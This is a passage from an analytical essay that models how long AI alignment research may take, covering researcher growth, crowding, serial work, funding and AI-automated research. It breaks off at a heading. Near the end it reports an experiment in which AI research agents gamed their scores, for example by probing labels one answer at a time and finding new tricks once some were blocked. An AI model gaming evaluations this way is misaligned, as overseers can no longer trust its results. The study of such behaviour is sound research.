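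All three approaches leave out evidence of how close researchers are to succeeding, and the later history of AI forecasting shows how much that can matter. Davidson listed this as a weakness and expected it to make his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to under 5%. But progress was then faster than expected by most forecasters who did look at the systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all predicted slower progress than occurred.

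Forecasters still disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which the survey defined as outperforming top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost. A field that is 10% of the way to its research target and grows 20% a year would be about 12% of the way there at the end of 2027 and would reach the target around 2039.

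## Does every researcher-year count the same?

The 2039 date for a field that is 10% done is based on counting every researcher-year equally, so that 10,000 people achieve as much in one year as 1,000 people do in ten. In practice, people duplicate each other's work, some steps have to wait for others, newcomers need training, and old results become outdated. These problems can delay the date by decades if they slow the growth of useful work, but they delay it much less if they reduce useful work by a constant proportion.

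### Crowding

Economists account for duplicated work by assuming that yearly progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is called the stepping-on-toes parameter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that a λ below one means researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make 41% more progress.

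If N grows as e^(kt), N^λ grows as e^(λkt). The derivation of the completion date then works as before, with λk in place of k, and the fraction-done rule becomes

T = ln(1/f)/(λk)

Here f is the share of the total progress that has been made so far, which is no longer the same as the share of researcher-years. The table applies the rule to a field of 1,000 researchers that is 10% done and grows 20% a year.

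| λ | Extra progress from doubling headcount | Years to finish | Headcount at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12.6 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 16.8 | 21,500 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25.3 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 31.6 | 316,000 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 63.1 | 100 million |

At λ = 0.5, the date moves from 2039 to 2052. The workforce in the last row is impossible, because 100 million is far more people than do research of any kind today. If crowding is that severe, recruitment can't complete the research.

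Crowding also makes the effort target depend on the size of the field. At λ = 0.5, a field that stayed at 1,000 people would need about 99 years, or 99,000 researcher-years, to make the remaining 90% of the progress. The growing field would finish in 25 years, 74 years sooner, but would use 543,000 researcher-years, five and a half times as many.

### Economists' estimates of crowding

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that research yields less than it used to. They divided the growth rate of American productivity by the number of researchers that the country's research spending could pay for. Since the 1930s, that number had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had fallen, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Growth per researcher also fell in most of the narrower fields they studied.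 For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

It would be a mistake to subtract 5% a year from the growth of alignment research on this basis. Progress per researcher can fall because too many people are working at once, or because they have already found the easy ideas, and only crowding changes the formula. The research model behind Davidson's trials shows why, once it allows for crowding. With A for the level of technology, I for research input, and θ and β as constants, it becomes

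(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

A positive β means each further percentage improvement is harder than the last. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) solve the equation in *Estimating Idea Production* and find that A^β rises in proportion to the integral of I^λ over time. If λ is one and I is headcount, that integral is cumulative effort, as in Davidson's version. In that case, harder ideas increase the total researcher-years needed, but each researcher-year counts equally toward that total.

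The historical record hardly separates the two causes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a β of 3.1 for the American economy if there is no crowding, but 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Erdil and colleagues estimated both λ and β from the data that Bloom and colleagues had used. They got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so they couldn't rule out a λ of zero. Research input and productivity had risen together so closely that 66 years of data amounted to only about three independent observations. Alignment would have the same problem even if someone found a good measure of its progress, because steady growth in both headcount and results reveals only the ratio of λ to β.

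The evidence is clearer for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with detailed records of its playing strength and of the tests its developers run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests a day as the research input and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But this input counts tests rather than people, and Stockfish's contributors all work on the same program. Alignment researchers work on many separate questions, which should reduce duplication. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, nevertheless uses about 0.4 for human labour in AI software research, citing a lack of better data.

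Other estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research by labour. They also found signs of publication bias. Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on λ, and use 1 in their main results and 0.75 as a check. They also mention one economist who considered values above 1, because researchers can help each other.

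They also point out that crowding should be worse when a field expands suddenly than when it expands gradually. That is a reason for caution about alignment, whose headcount grows by 20% a year or more, compared with 4.3% for American research since the 1930s. But young fields can become more productive before they become less so. In their data, the years of life saved per publication on cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall. A λ between 0.4 and 1 seems reasonable for alignment, but that is a judgement based on other fields. With that range, a field that is 10% done would be completed in 13 to 32 years.

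### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any moment a field can use only so many researchers productively, and that better tools and coordination raise the limit. Without such a limit, even a field with a low λ could reach any rate of progress by hiring enough people, which Trammell considers implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. If alignment could use only 5,000 researchers, the standard example would reach that number after 8.8 years and then add 5,000 useful researcher-years a year. Reaching 100,000 researcher-years would take 24.4 years instead of 16.2.

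Computer scientists describe a similar limit with Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI. If a share p of a job can be split among N workers and the rest can't, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

As the number of workers N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If a tenth of the work is serial, with each step waiting for the one before, a thousand workers speed up the job 9.9 times and a million speed it up 10 times. Extra people can even do harm because, according to Brooks's law, adding people to a late project increases the effort spent on communication, roughly with the square of the team's size.

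Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that the main bottleneck in alignment is serial work, which can't be divided among many people. He expects that engineers can work in parallel once someone has invented the right framework, but inventing it may take one person several years of sustained thought. A forum thread on his argument, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

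Soares also finds that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, each new researcher with a strong vision starts in a new direction. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano don't speed each other up, and later leading researchers didn't speed up either of them. Assistants and good support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares has tried several ways to get leading researchers to stack, and none worked, though he allows that others might succeed.

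To illustrate this, he imagines that every approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The first person to start would finish first, 30 years later, and adding more researchers would not change that date. He accepts that real approaches take different lengths of time, so more people should bring the date forward a little.

How much extra researchers help depends on how much the approaches vary in length. If each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher needs 30 years on average. With four researchers starting together on separate approaches, the first success comes after an average of 24 years, and with nineteen it comes after 21. Adding more researchers can never bring it below 20. But if an approach were equally likely to succeed in any year, however long someone had worked on it, four researchers would need a quarter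 of the time on average, even if they never cooperated. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on every approach needing some minimum time, and the fact that researchers pursue separate directions doesn't establish that there is one.

If the longest chain of steps still ahead takes M years, the work can't be finished in less than M years, even if the formula gives a smaller T. With a target of 100,000 researcher-years and a ten-year chain, the standard example's 20% annual growth gives a completion time of 16.2 years, so the chain makes no difference. Raising growth to 44% a year would shorten the time to ten years, but faster growth wouldn't shorten it further.

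Nobody knows how long the chain of serial research is. Toby Ord, a philosopher writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, compared such research to a skyscraper, in which each storey has to wait for the one below. But he was less certain of this than of any other consideration he discussed, and the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. A minimum of two years would hardly ever matter. The cases of Einstein and Grothendieck suggest a longer minimum, but still much less than 30 years. Even in the 30-year toy case, the first approach would succeed early, in 2031, if the clock started in 2001, when *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* begins its count. Soares's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that recruitment helps than to expect a late date.

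The argument also assumes that the hardest parts of alignment are theoretical. Experiments on existing models are easier to divide among researchers, though each still takes time and often depends on the results of an earlier one.

### Newcomers

A fast-growing field always has many beginners. If nobody leaves and the field grows at an annual rate r, researchers with less than two years' experience make up a share 1 − (1 + r)^(−2) of it. For the table, we assume that these beginners achieve half as much as experienced researchers.

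| Annual growth | Share with under two years' experience | Output compared with an all-experienced field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 91% |
| 20% | 31% | 85% |
| 50% | 56% | 72% |
| 100% | 75% | 63% |

Departures make the field less experienced, because it has to hire replacements as well as the people it needs to grow. If 10% of researchers at every experience level leave each year, a field growing 20% a year is 44% beginners and produces 78% of its full output.

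These losses have little effect on the date. At a constant growth rate, the mix of beginners and experienced researchers stays the same, so output is a constant fraction of headcount and also grows at rate k. Past work came from an equally inexperienced workforce, so the fraction-done rule still gives 12.6 years for a field that is 10% done. The date changes only if the effort target is measured in years of experienced work. The standard example would then reach 10,000 researcher-years in 6.3 years instead of 5.7, and 100,000 in 17.1 instead of 16.2.

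Inexperience matters more when growth speeds up, because the share of beginners rises. If growth jumps from 20% to 50% a year, the field has 2,250 people after two years instead of 1,440. The 810 additional people are all beginners, so they do the work of 405 experienced researchers. After five years, a field that started with 10% of its work done has finished 36%, compared with 40% if beginners were fully productive from the start.

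The assumption that beginners are half as productive is only an illustration. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's research declines steadily over a career, but also that young researchers are less able on average, because the more able ones keep publishing for longer. Half may therefore be too low for a talented beginner, but the table leaves out the time experienced people spend training beginners.

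Training may also take longer as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were filing their first patents at older ages and that research teams had grown. If alignment researchers came to need four years of training instead of two, more than half of a field growing 20% a year would be beginners, and average output per researcher would drop from 85% to 74% of an experienced researcher's.

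### Results that go out of date

Some old research stops being useful because AI systems change, and some because people forget it. Suppose the useful stock of research, K, gains one unit for every researcher-year and loses a fraction δ of its value each year:

dK/dt = N − δK

If headcount N grows at a constant rate k, K approaches N/(k + δ), compared with N/k if nothing goes out of date. Because k and δ are constant, K then grows at the same rate as headcount.

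Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use a more general version of this equation. In their model, the stock of research R depends on yearly spending x:

dR/dt = x^η·R^α − δR

The exponent η plays the same role as λ, but for money. Cook's guess is 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling the budget adds only 23% to yearly progress. A positive α makes research easier as the stock grows, and a negative α makes it harder. They describe research with a negative α as serial, because progress comes to depend on a few problems that few people can solve. But in their model a large enough budget can still produce progress at any speed, so a negative α doesn't set an earliest possible date, whereas Soares's argument does. Cook left α at zero, unsure which effect was stronger.

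For δ, Cook guessed 3% a year, with a range of 1% to 20%. He had estimated that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived in 2050. The essay spreads this loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away, so his estimate implies a loss of 4% to 16% a year for research on language models. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each guess, and sometimes only five.

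| Yearly loss, δ | Useful stock in the standard example | Share of all past work | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 100% | 12.6 |
| 3% | 4,700 | 86% | 13.5 |
| 20% | 2,600 | 48% | 16.7 |

The last column assumes that the field has done 10% of the necessary researcher-years, but that only work that is still useful counts towards the target. If the 10% estimate already excludes obsolete work, the figure is 12.6 years in every row.

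Rapid growth limits the damage from obsolescence because most of the work is recent. If headcount stopped growing, the stock of useful work would level off at N/δ. A thousand researchers could never accumulate more than about 33,000 useful researcher-years if past work lost 3% of its usefulness a year. Crowding makes obsolescence worse because it slows the growth of yearly progress, so more of the stock is old. If yearly progress rises with N^0.3, it grows by only about 5.5% a year, and a 3% annual loss leaves 65% of past progress useful instead of 86%.

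### Unequal talent

De Solla Price estimated that 1,000 of a country's million publishing scientists write half of its literature. This follows a square-root rule, since 1,000 is the square root of a million. Under the same rule, about 32 people in a field of 1,000 alignment researchers would write half of the publications.

Even such extreme inequality doesn't affect the growth rate if new recruits vary in ability as much as existing researchers do. A field twice the size then has about twice as many exceptional people, and average ability stays the same. But if the most able people join first, each expansion lowers the average. If only the top researchers matter and their number grows with the square root of headcount, useful work grows half as fast as headcount, as it does with crowding at λ = 0.5. A field that is 10% done then needs 25 more years to finish.

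The average ability of researchers in general seems to have fallen as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, combined earnings data with a model in which people choose whether to become researchers, and concluded that the fall was substantial. They think it explains much of the decline in research productivity and is a transitional effect of the sector's expansion. That is only partly reassuring for alignment, because the field is still expanding quickly.

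Alignment may also differ from research in general. Many of its first researchers joined because they were worried about AI when few others were, and being worried about a risk doesn't make someone good at reducing it. Applications to training programmes such as MATS have since risen quickly. If places rise more slowly than applications, the programmes can be more selective, and the average recruit may be getting better. The headcounts can't show whether this is happening.

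### Work on the wrong problem

Even a talented, experienced researcher can spend years on work that turns out not to matter. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Early work is therefore more likely to address the wrong part of the problem or to repeat what others would have done anyway.

In a growing field, a mistake that people eventually correct causes surprisingly little delay. Suppose the field in the standard example has done 5,500 of the 55,000 researcher-years it needs when researchers discover that some of that work was worthless.

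| Work that turns out to be worthless | Years from now to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Everything so far | 13.2 |
| Everything so far and for the next 5 years | 13.8 |
| Everything so far and for the next 10 years | 15.3 |

Losing all of the field's past work would set it back about six months, because the workforce near the end is large enough to replace those 5,500 researcher-years in that time. This assumes that headcount keeps growing throughout and that everyone can switch to the right problem as soon as they recognise it.

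A mistake that continues causes a much longer delay. If only a tenth of all work, past and future, addresses the right problem, a field that appears to be 10% done is 1% done. At 20% annual growth, it needs 25 years to finish instead of 12.6.

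## How long can the workforce keep growing exponentially?

No workforce can grow 20% a year forever, and the later completion dates require that growth to continue for a long time. In the standard example, the field has about 19,000 researchers when it reaches the 100,000 target and about 183,000 when it reaches the 1,000,000 target. By comparison, the four AI companies whose safety staff Olson counted have a little more than 11,000 employees in total, across all jobs. If growth slows before the field is large enough, completion comes later than the formula gives.

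### Growth with a ceiling

Logistic growth is the usual model for something that starts out growing exponentially and then levels off. It adds one factor to the exponential rule, which shrinks as headcount N approaches a ceiling C:

dN/dt = g·N·(1 − N/C)

While the field is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and headcount grows at nearly the continuous rate g. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of g, and at the ceiling it is zero. For a field of 1,000 with a ceiling of 10,000, the bracket is already 0.9, so g must be 0.182/0.9, or 0.203, to match the standard example's growth today.

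| Years from now | Headcount without a ceiling | Headcount with a ceiling of 10,000 | Yearly growth with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 2,488 | 2,343 | 17% |
| 10 | 6,192 | 4,572 | 12% |
| 15 | 15,407 | 6,988 | 6% |
| 20 | 38,338 | 8,646 | 3% |

After five years the two headcounts differ by only 6%, much less than the uncertainty in any published count of alignment researchers. Steady growth so far is therefore not evidence that the real field can grow without limit.

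Adding up the area under the logistic curve and solving for time, as before, gives

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + (C/N0)·(e^(gE/C) − 1))

With a ceiling of 10,000, reaching the 100,000 target takes 20.7 years. In this case gE/C is 2.03, and e raised to that power is 7.58. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 gives 66.8. The natural logarithm of 66.8 is 4.20, and dividing that by 0.203 gives 20.7.

| Ceiling | 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 researcher-years | 1,000,000 researcher-years |
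|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 researchers | 6.0 years | 27.0 years | 207 years |
| 10,000 researchers | 5.8 years | 20.7 years | 111 years |
| 50,000 researchers | 5.7 years | 17.0 years | 40.9 years |
| 100,000 researchers | 5.7 years | 16.6 years | 34.1 years |
| None | 5.7 years | 16.2 years | 28.6 years |

A ceiling of 10,000 people hardly affects the smallest target, because even without a ceiling the field would have only 2,820 people when it reached that target. In the formula, when gE/C is small, e^(gE/C) − 1 is almost equal to gE/C, so C cancels and leaves the original completion-date formula. This approximation holds for targets well below C/g, which is about 49,000 researcher-years with this ceiling. For a target far above that, the field spends most of its time at the ceiling. The million researcher-years would take 10,000 people 100 years, and growing to that size adds 11 years.

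The gradual slowdown also delays the target. If the field grew 20% a year until it had 10,000 people and then abruptly stopped growing, it would reach the 100,000 target in 17.7 years. Logistic growth takes three years longer because growth slows long before the field reaches its ceiling.

In the standard example, a field that is 10% done has about 49,000 researcher-years of work left, just enough for a ceiling of 10,000 researchers to begin to matter. The ceiling delays completion from 2039 to 2041, since the remaining work takes 14.3 years instead of 12.6.

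### The growth of science since the 1960s

De Solla Price expected science as a whole to level off. In a 1963 passage quoted by Pendlebury in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he noted that science had grown by five orders of magnitude in about 250 years. Two more orders of magnitude, he wrote, would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He suspected the slowdown had already begun.

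Thirty years later, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein argued in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that growth had ended. He reported that American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. At the same rate of growth, the number would have reached 10,000 by the time he spoke, but it had stayed around 1,000 since 1970. He described the two decades before 1970 as a golden age, when the federal government had taken on funding basic research and expanding universities had jobs for the growing number of new doctors.

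Goodstein also compared de Solla Price's graph, which extrapolated to a million scientific journals by 2000, with the roughly 40,000 journals that existed in 1994. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the graph counts every journal ever founded and the 40,000 excludes those that had closed, but closures are unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap.

The doctorates are better evidence, but they measure how many people enter physics each year, and headcount keeps rising for decades after entry levels off. If everyone who earned a doctorate worked in physics for 40 years, the growth in doctorates from 1900 to 1970, nearly 7% a year, would have produced a workforce of about 14,000 by 1970. If entry had then stayed at 1,000 people a year, the workforce would have reached 40,000 by 2010. Likewise, if recruitment to alignment stopped growing, the field would still expand until as many people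 left each year as joined.

Growth continued outside the United States. Gastfriend, writing partly in reply to Goodstein, found that the number of doctorates in five countries doubled every 18 years after 1961, and that the number of patents granted each year doubled about every 19 years. He also cited research in which the number of papers doubled every nine years in the late 20th century. In *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, Baker and Powell (2024), sociologists who study universities, put the growth in papers since 1980 at 8% to 9% a year. They attribute this growth to the spread of higher education. More than two-fifths of the world's 19- to 23-year-olds are now enrolled, and teaching income pays for much of their teachers' research.

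Baker and Powell consider de Solla Price's forecast spectacularly wrong, which is too harsh if the question is how many scientists there are. A doubling time of 18 years means growth of 3.9% a year, less than half the growth in papers and a little slower than the rate de Solla Price observed. Papers per scientist, or the number of scientists without doctorates, must have risen as well. De Solla Price's argument that growth must end still holds, although he was wrong about when.

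The history suggests that each source of recruits has a limit, and that a field can keep growing by finding new sources. After American physics levelled off, China and other countries supplied the next recruits. Alignment has much more room to grow than science did, because it can recruit from the rest of science. If the world has 5 million scientists, a round figure, and their number grows 3.9% a year, an alignment field of 1,000 growing 20% a year would outnumber them in 59 years. Its growth has to slow before then, but the standard example reaches even the million target in half that time, so any limit near 10,000 researchers would have to come from something scarcer than scientists.

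### Young research fields

A small field's growth depends on demand for its work and on funding. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons that Open Philanthropy could apply to research on AI risk. He found that obvious methods, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. Their share of the growth varies widely, because some fields owe more to outside events.

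Bioethics benefited from both philanthropy and demand for ethical advice. Philanthropists paid for its first institutes, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Heart transplants and other new treatments, along with scandals over medical experiments, had created a demand for ethical advice that doctors were slow to meet. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

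Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, 4.3% of the larger American hospitals in a 1983 survey had one, and 60% of hospitals had one by 1985, after a presidential commission recommended them. Almost all have one today, so adoption can't grow much further. Laws requiring AI developers to do safety work might cause a similar jump, but much of the new work would probably be inspection, which adds little to cumulative research effort.

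Muehlhauser thinks that hostility between advocates and scientists in neighbouring fields may have stunted cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. The advocates had courted the public before doing much technical work, and had disparaged the cryobiologists and chemists whose help they needed. Alignment could face a similar problem with machine learning, its nearest neighbour and the field most of its recruits would have to come from. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* warns that openly treating AI capabilities researchers as adversaries harms the field when it needs their cooperation. These cases show what can help or hinder a field, but they concern courses, committees and reputations more than headcounts, so they give no growth rate for the formula.

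### Applicants for alignment work

A shortage of willing applicants does not seem to be limiting the growth of the alignment workforce. Kidd estimates that applications to MATS grow 40% to 70% a year, while the field grows only about 25%. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post by someone who helped to expand MATS, gives a wider gap. Applications there grow 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from would-be mentors, while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold.

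MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the actual numbers of completed applications for five successive programmes, ending with summer 2026, as 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. With two programmes a year, the first and last are two years apart, so applications grew by an average of 37% a year, slightly below Kidd's range but still faster than 20% to 25%. The summer 2026 programme had places for 120 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, or one for every 18 applicants.

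Kidd said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that employers have money and clearly need staff but find few applicants who meet their standard. Growth in applications therefore doesn't prove that the field could hire all the applicants. Fast-growing teams need recruits who can soon lead others, because managers are already stretched. One manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. That team was tripling in size each year, and the non-profit FAR AI was doubling.

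METR also has trouble hiring. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but couldn't find the people. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. McAleese had listed 31 technical staff there a year earlier.

A shortage of experienced people limits how fast the field grows more than how large it can become. Some of today's recruits will be able to lead teams in a few years, so the supply of leaders grows along with the field. The formula should therefore account for this shortage in the growth rate. A fixed budget, however, limits the field's size because it can pay only a certain number of salaries.

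### Money for alignment work

Kidd and Barnes disagree with *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, which treats money as the limit on growth. The figures for 2026 make a general shortage of money hard to believe. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and reports more promising projects than people to work on them.

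That is a sixfold rise in two years, whereas a field growing 21% to 38% a year would have expanded by only 46% to 90%. Part of the extra money pays for computing and for higher salaries to compete with AI companies, and some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. New organisations may hire some of their staff from existing ones, which doesn't add to the field's headcount.

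Money can also be plentiful overall and scarce at a particular organisation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, attributes this to a shortage of people who can assess projects. According to the post, a new recruit can be expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that recruit the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Manifund (2026), a funding platform, counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each.

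One reader doubted this and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The reader also pointed to a smaller fund whose temporary staff give away millions after a month or two of investigation. The author replied that such organisations may be waiting for a review, looking for other funders, or proposing work that is good but not good enough. These reasons would explain how an organisation can be short of money while its largest funder has plenty. Kidd, Barnes and Coefficient Giving were all trying to recruit when they described people as the bottleneck, so their claim calls for some caution, but the sums committed support it.

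At roughly $500,000 per researcher per year, close to the top of METR's pay range, $1 billion would pay 2,000 researchers for a year, more than the technical field now has. The 19,000 researchers working when the 100,000 target is reached would cost about $9.6 billion a year, and the 183,000 working when the million target is reached would cost about $92 billion. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. A quarter of that would cover the smaller workforce, but all of it would cover less than half the cost of the larger one, and Coefficient Giving also supports biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare.

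Depending on AI companies for money is risky. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the other large donors are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's funding at once.

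If the standard example's field stopped growing after five years, it would have about 2,500 researchers. It would still reach the 10,000 target in 5.7 years, but the 100,000 target would take 42 years instead of 16. A field that is 10% done now would finish in 21.6 years instead of 12.6. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that the loss of funding might matter less because a crash deep enough to stop recruitment would probably also slow AI development, giving the smaller workforce more time.

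## What changes when AI systems do part of the research?

The calculations so far assume that people do all the research. AI systems now do some of it, and their contribution can grow much faster than a human workforce, because a company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the computing power.

Adding AI to the formula requires a unit that makes its work comparable with human work. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one human researcher. Suppose AI systems do the work of A0 researcher-equivalents today and this amount grows at a continuous rate g. Each workforce adds effort by the same rule as before, so the completion date T is the solution of

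(N0/k)·(e^(kT) − 1) + (A0/g)·(e^(gT) − 1) = E

The equation can't be rearranged to give T directly, but you can find T quickly by trial and error. AI work overtakes human work ln(N0/A0)/(g − k) years from now.

### An illustration with 100 researcher-equivalents

If we add AI work to the standard example, starting at 100 researcher-equivalents and tripling every year, then g is ln 3, or 1.099, and AI work overtakes human work after (ln 10)/0.916, or 2.5 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the exchange rate between AI and human work is assumed.

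| Effort target | Humans only | Humans and AI | Share of the work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 researcher-years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 48% |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 16.2 years | 6.3 years | 88% |
| 1,000,000 researcher-years | 28.6 years | 8.5 years | 98% |

A field that is 10% done would finish in 5.5 years instead of 12.6, or in 2032 instead of 2039.

Even more of the work now comes late. The first half of the 100,000 researcher-years takes about five and a half years, and the second half takes eight and a half months. By the end, AI systems are doing the work of 97,000 researchers, alongside 3,100 people.

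The next table changes one assumption at a time for the 100,000 target.

| What changes | Time to reach 100,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3 years |
| Human headcount stays flat, or grows 50% a year | 6.3 or 6.1 years |
| AI work starts at 10 or 1,000 researcher-equivalents | 8.3 or 4.2 years |
| AI work doubles, or grows tenfold, every year | 9.1 or 3.3 years |
| AI work starts two or five years later | 8.2 or 11.0 years |

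Growth in the human workforce makes little difference once AI systems do part of the research. Without AI, raising that growth from zero to 50% a year cuts the time needed from 100 years to 9.2, but with AI the same change saves less than three months. The AI systems would take 6.4 years by themselves, and the entire human field shortens that by only about six weeks.

The date depends mainly on when AI work becomes usable and how fast it grows, and less on the exchange rate. If the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about two years, because AI work takes roughly that long to grow tenfold. This assumes that a researcher-year of AI work counts as much as a human one, and that AI systems don't crowd each other the way human researchers do.

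### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could make progress on an open alignment problem without human help. The problem in their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People who have to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves face a similar problem.

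A method for this problem scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat responses and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

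This doesn't establish how many agent-hours equal one researcher-hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours, but nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. The cost is more informative. At $22 an hour, 2,000 agent-hours cost $44,000, less than a tenth of the roughly $500,000 that a researcher at the top of METR's pay range earns in a year. If an agent-hour were worth even a fifth of a researcher's hour, AI work would be cheaper.

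The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematical questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

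The successful ideas did not always work elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on new kinds of data, and one worked for both mathematics and programming while the other worked only for mathematics. When they applied one of the best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Agents also tended to converge on the same few ideas unless people gave each agent a different direction to explore.

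A later experiment addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor checked their code for shortcuts before anyone scored it. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't known about, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

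For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

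Both experiments used problems that a computer can score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Benchmarks already measure many alignment faults, but nobody knows what share of the remaining work these faults represent.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

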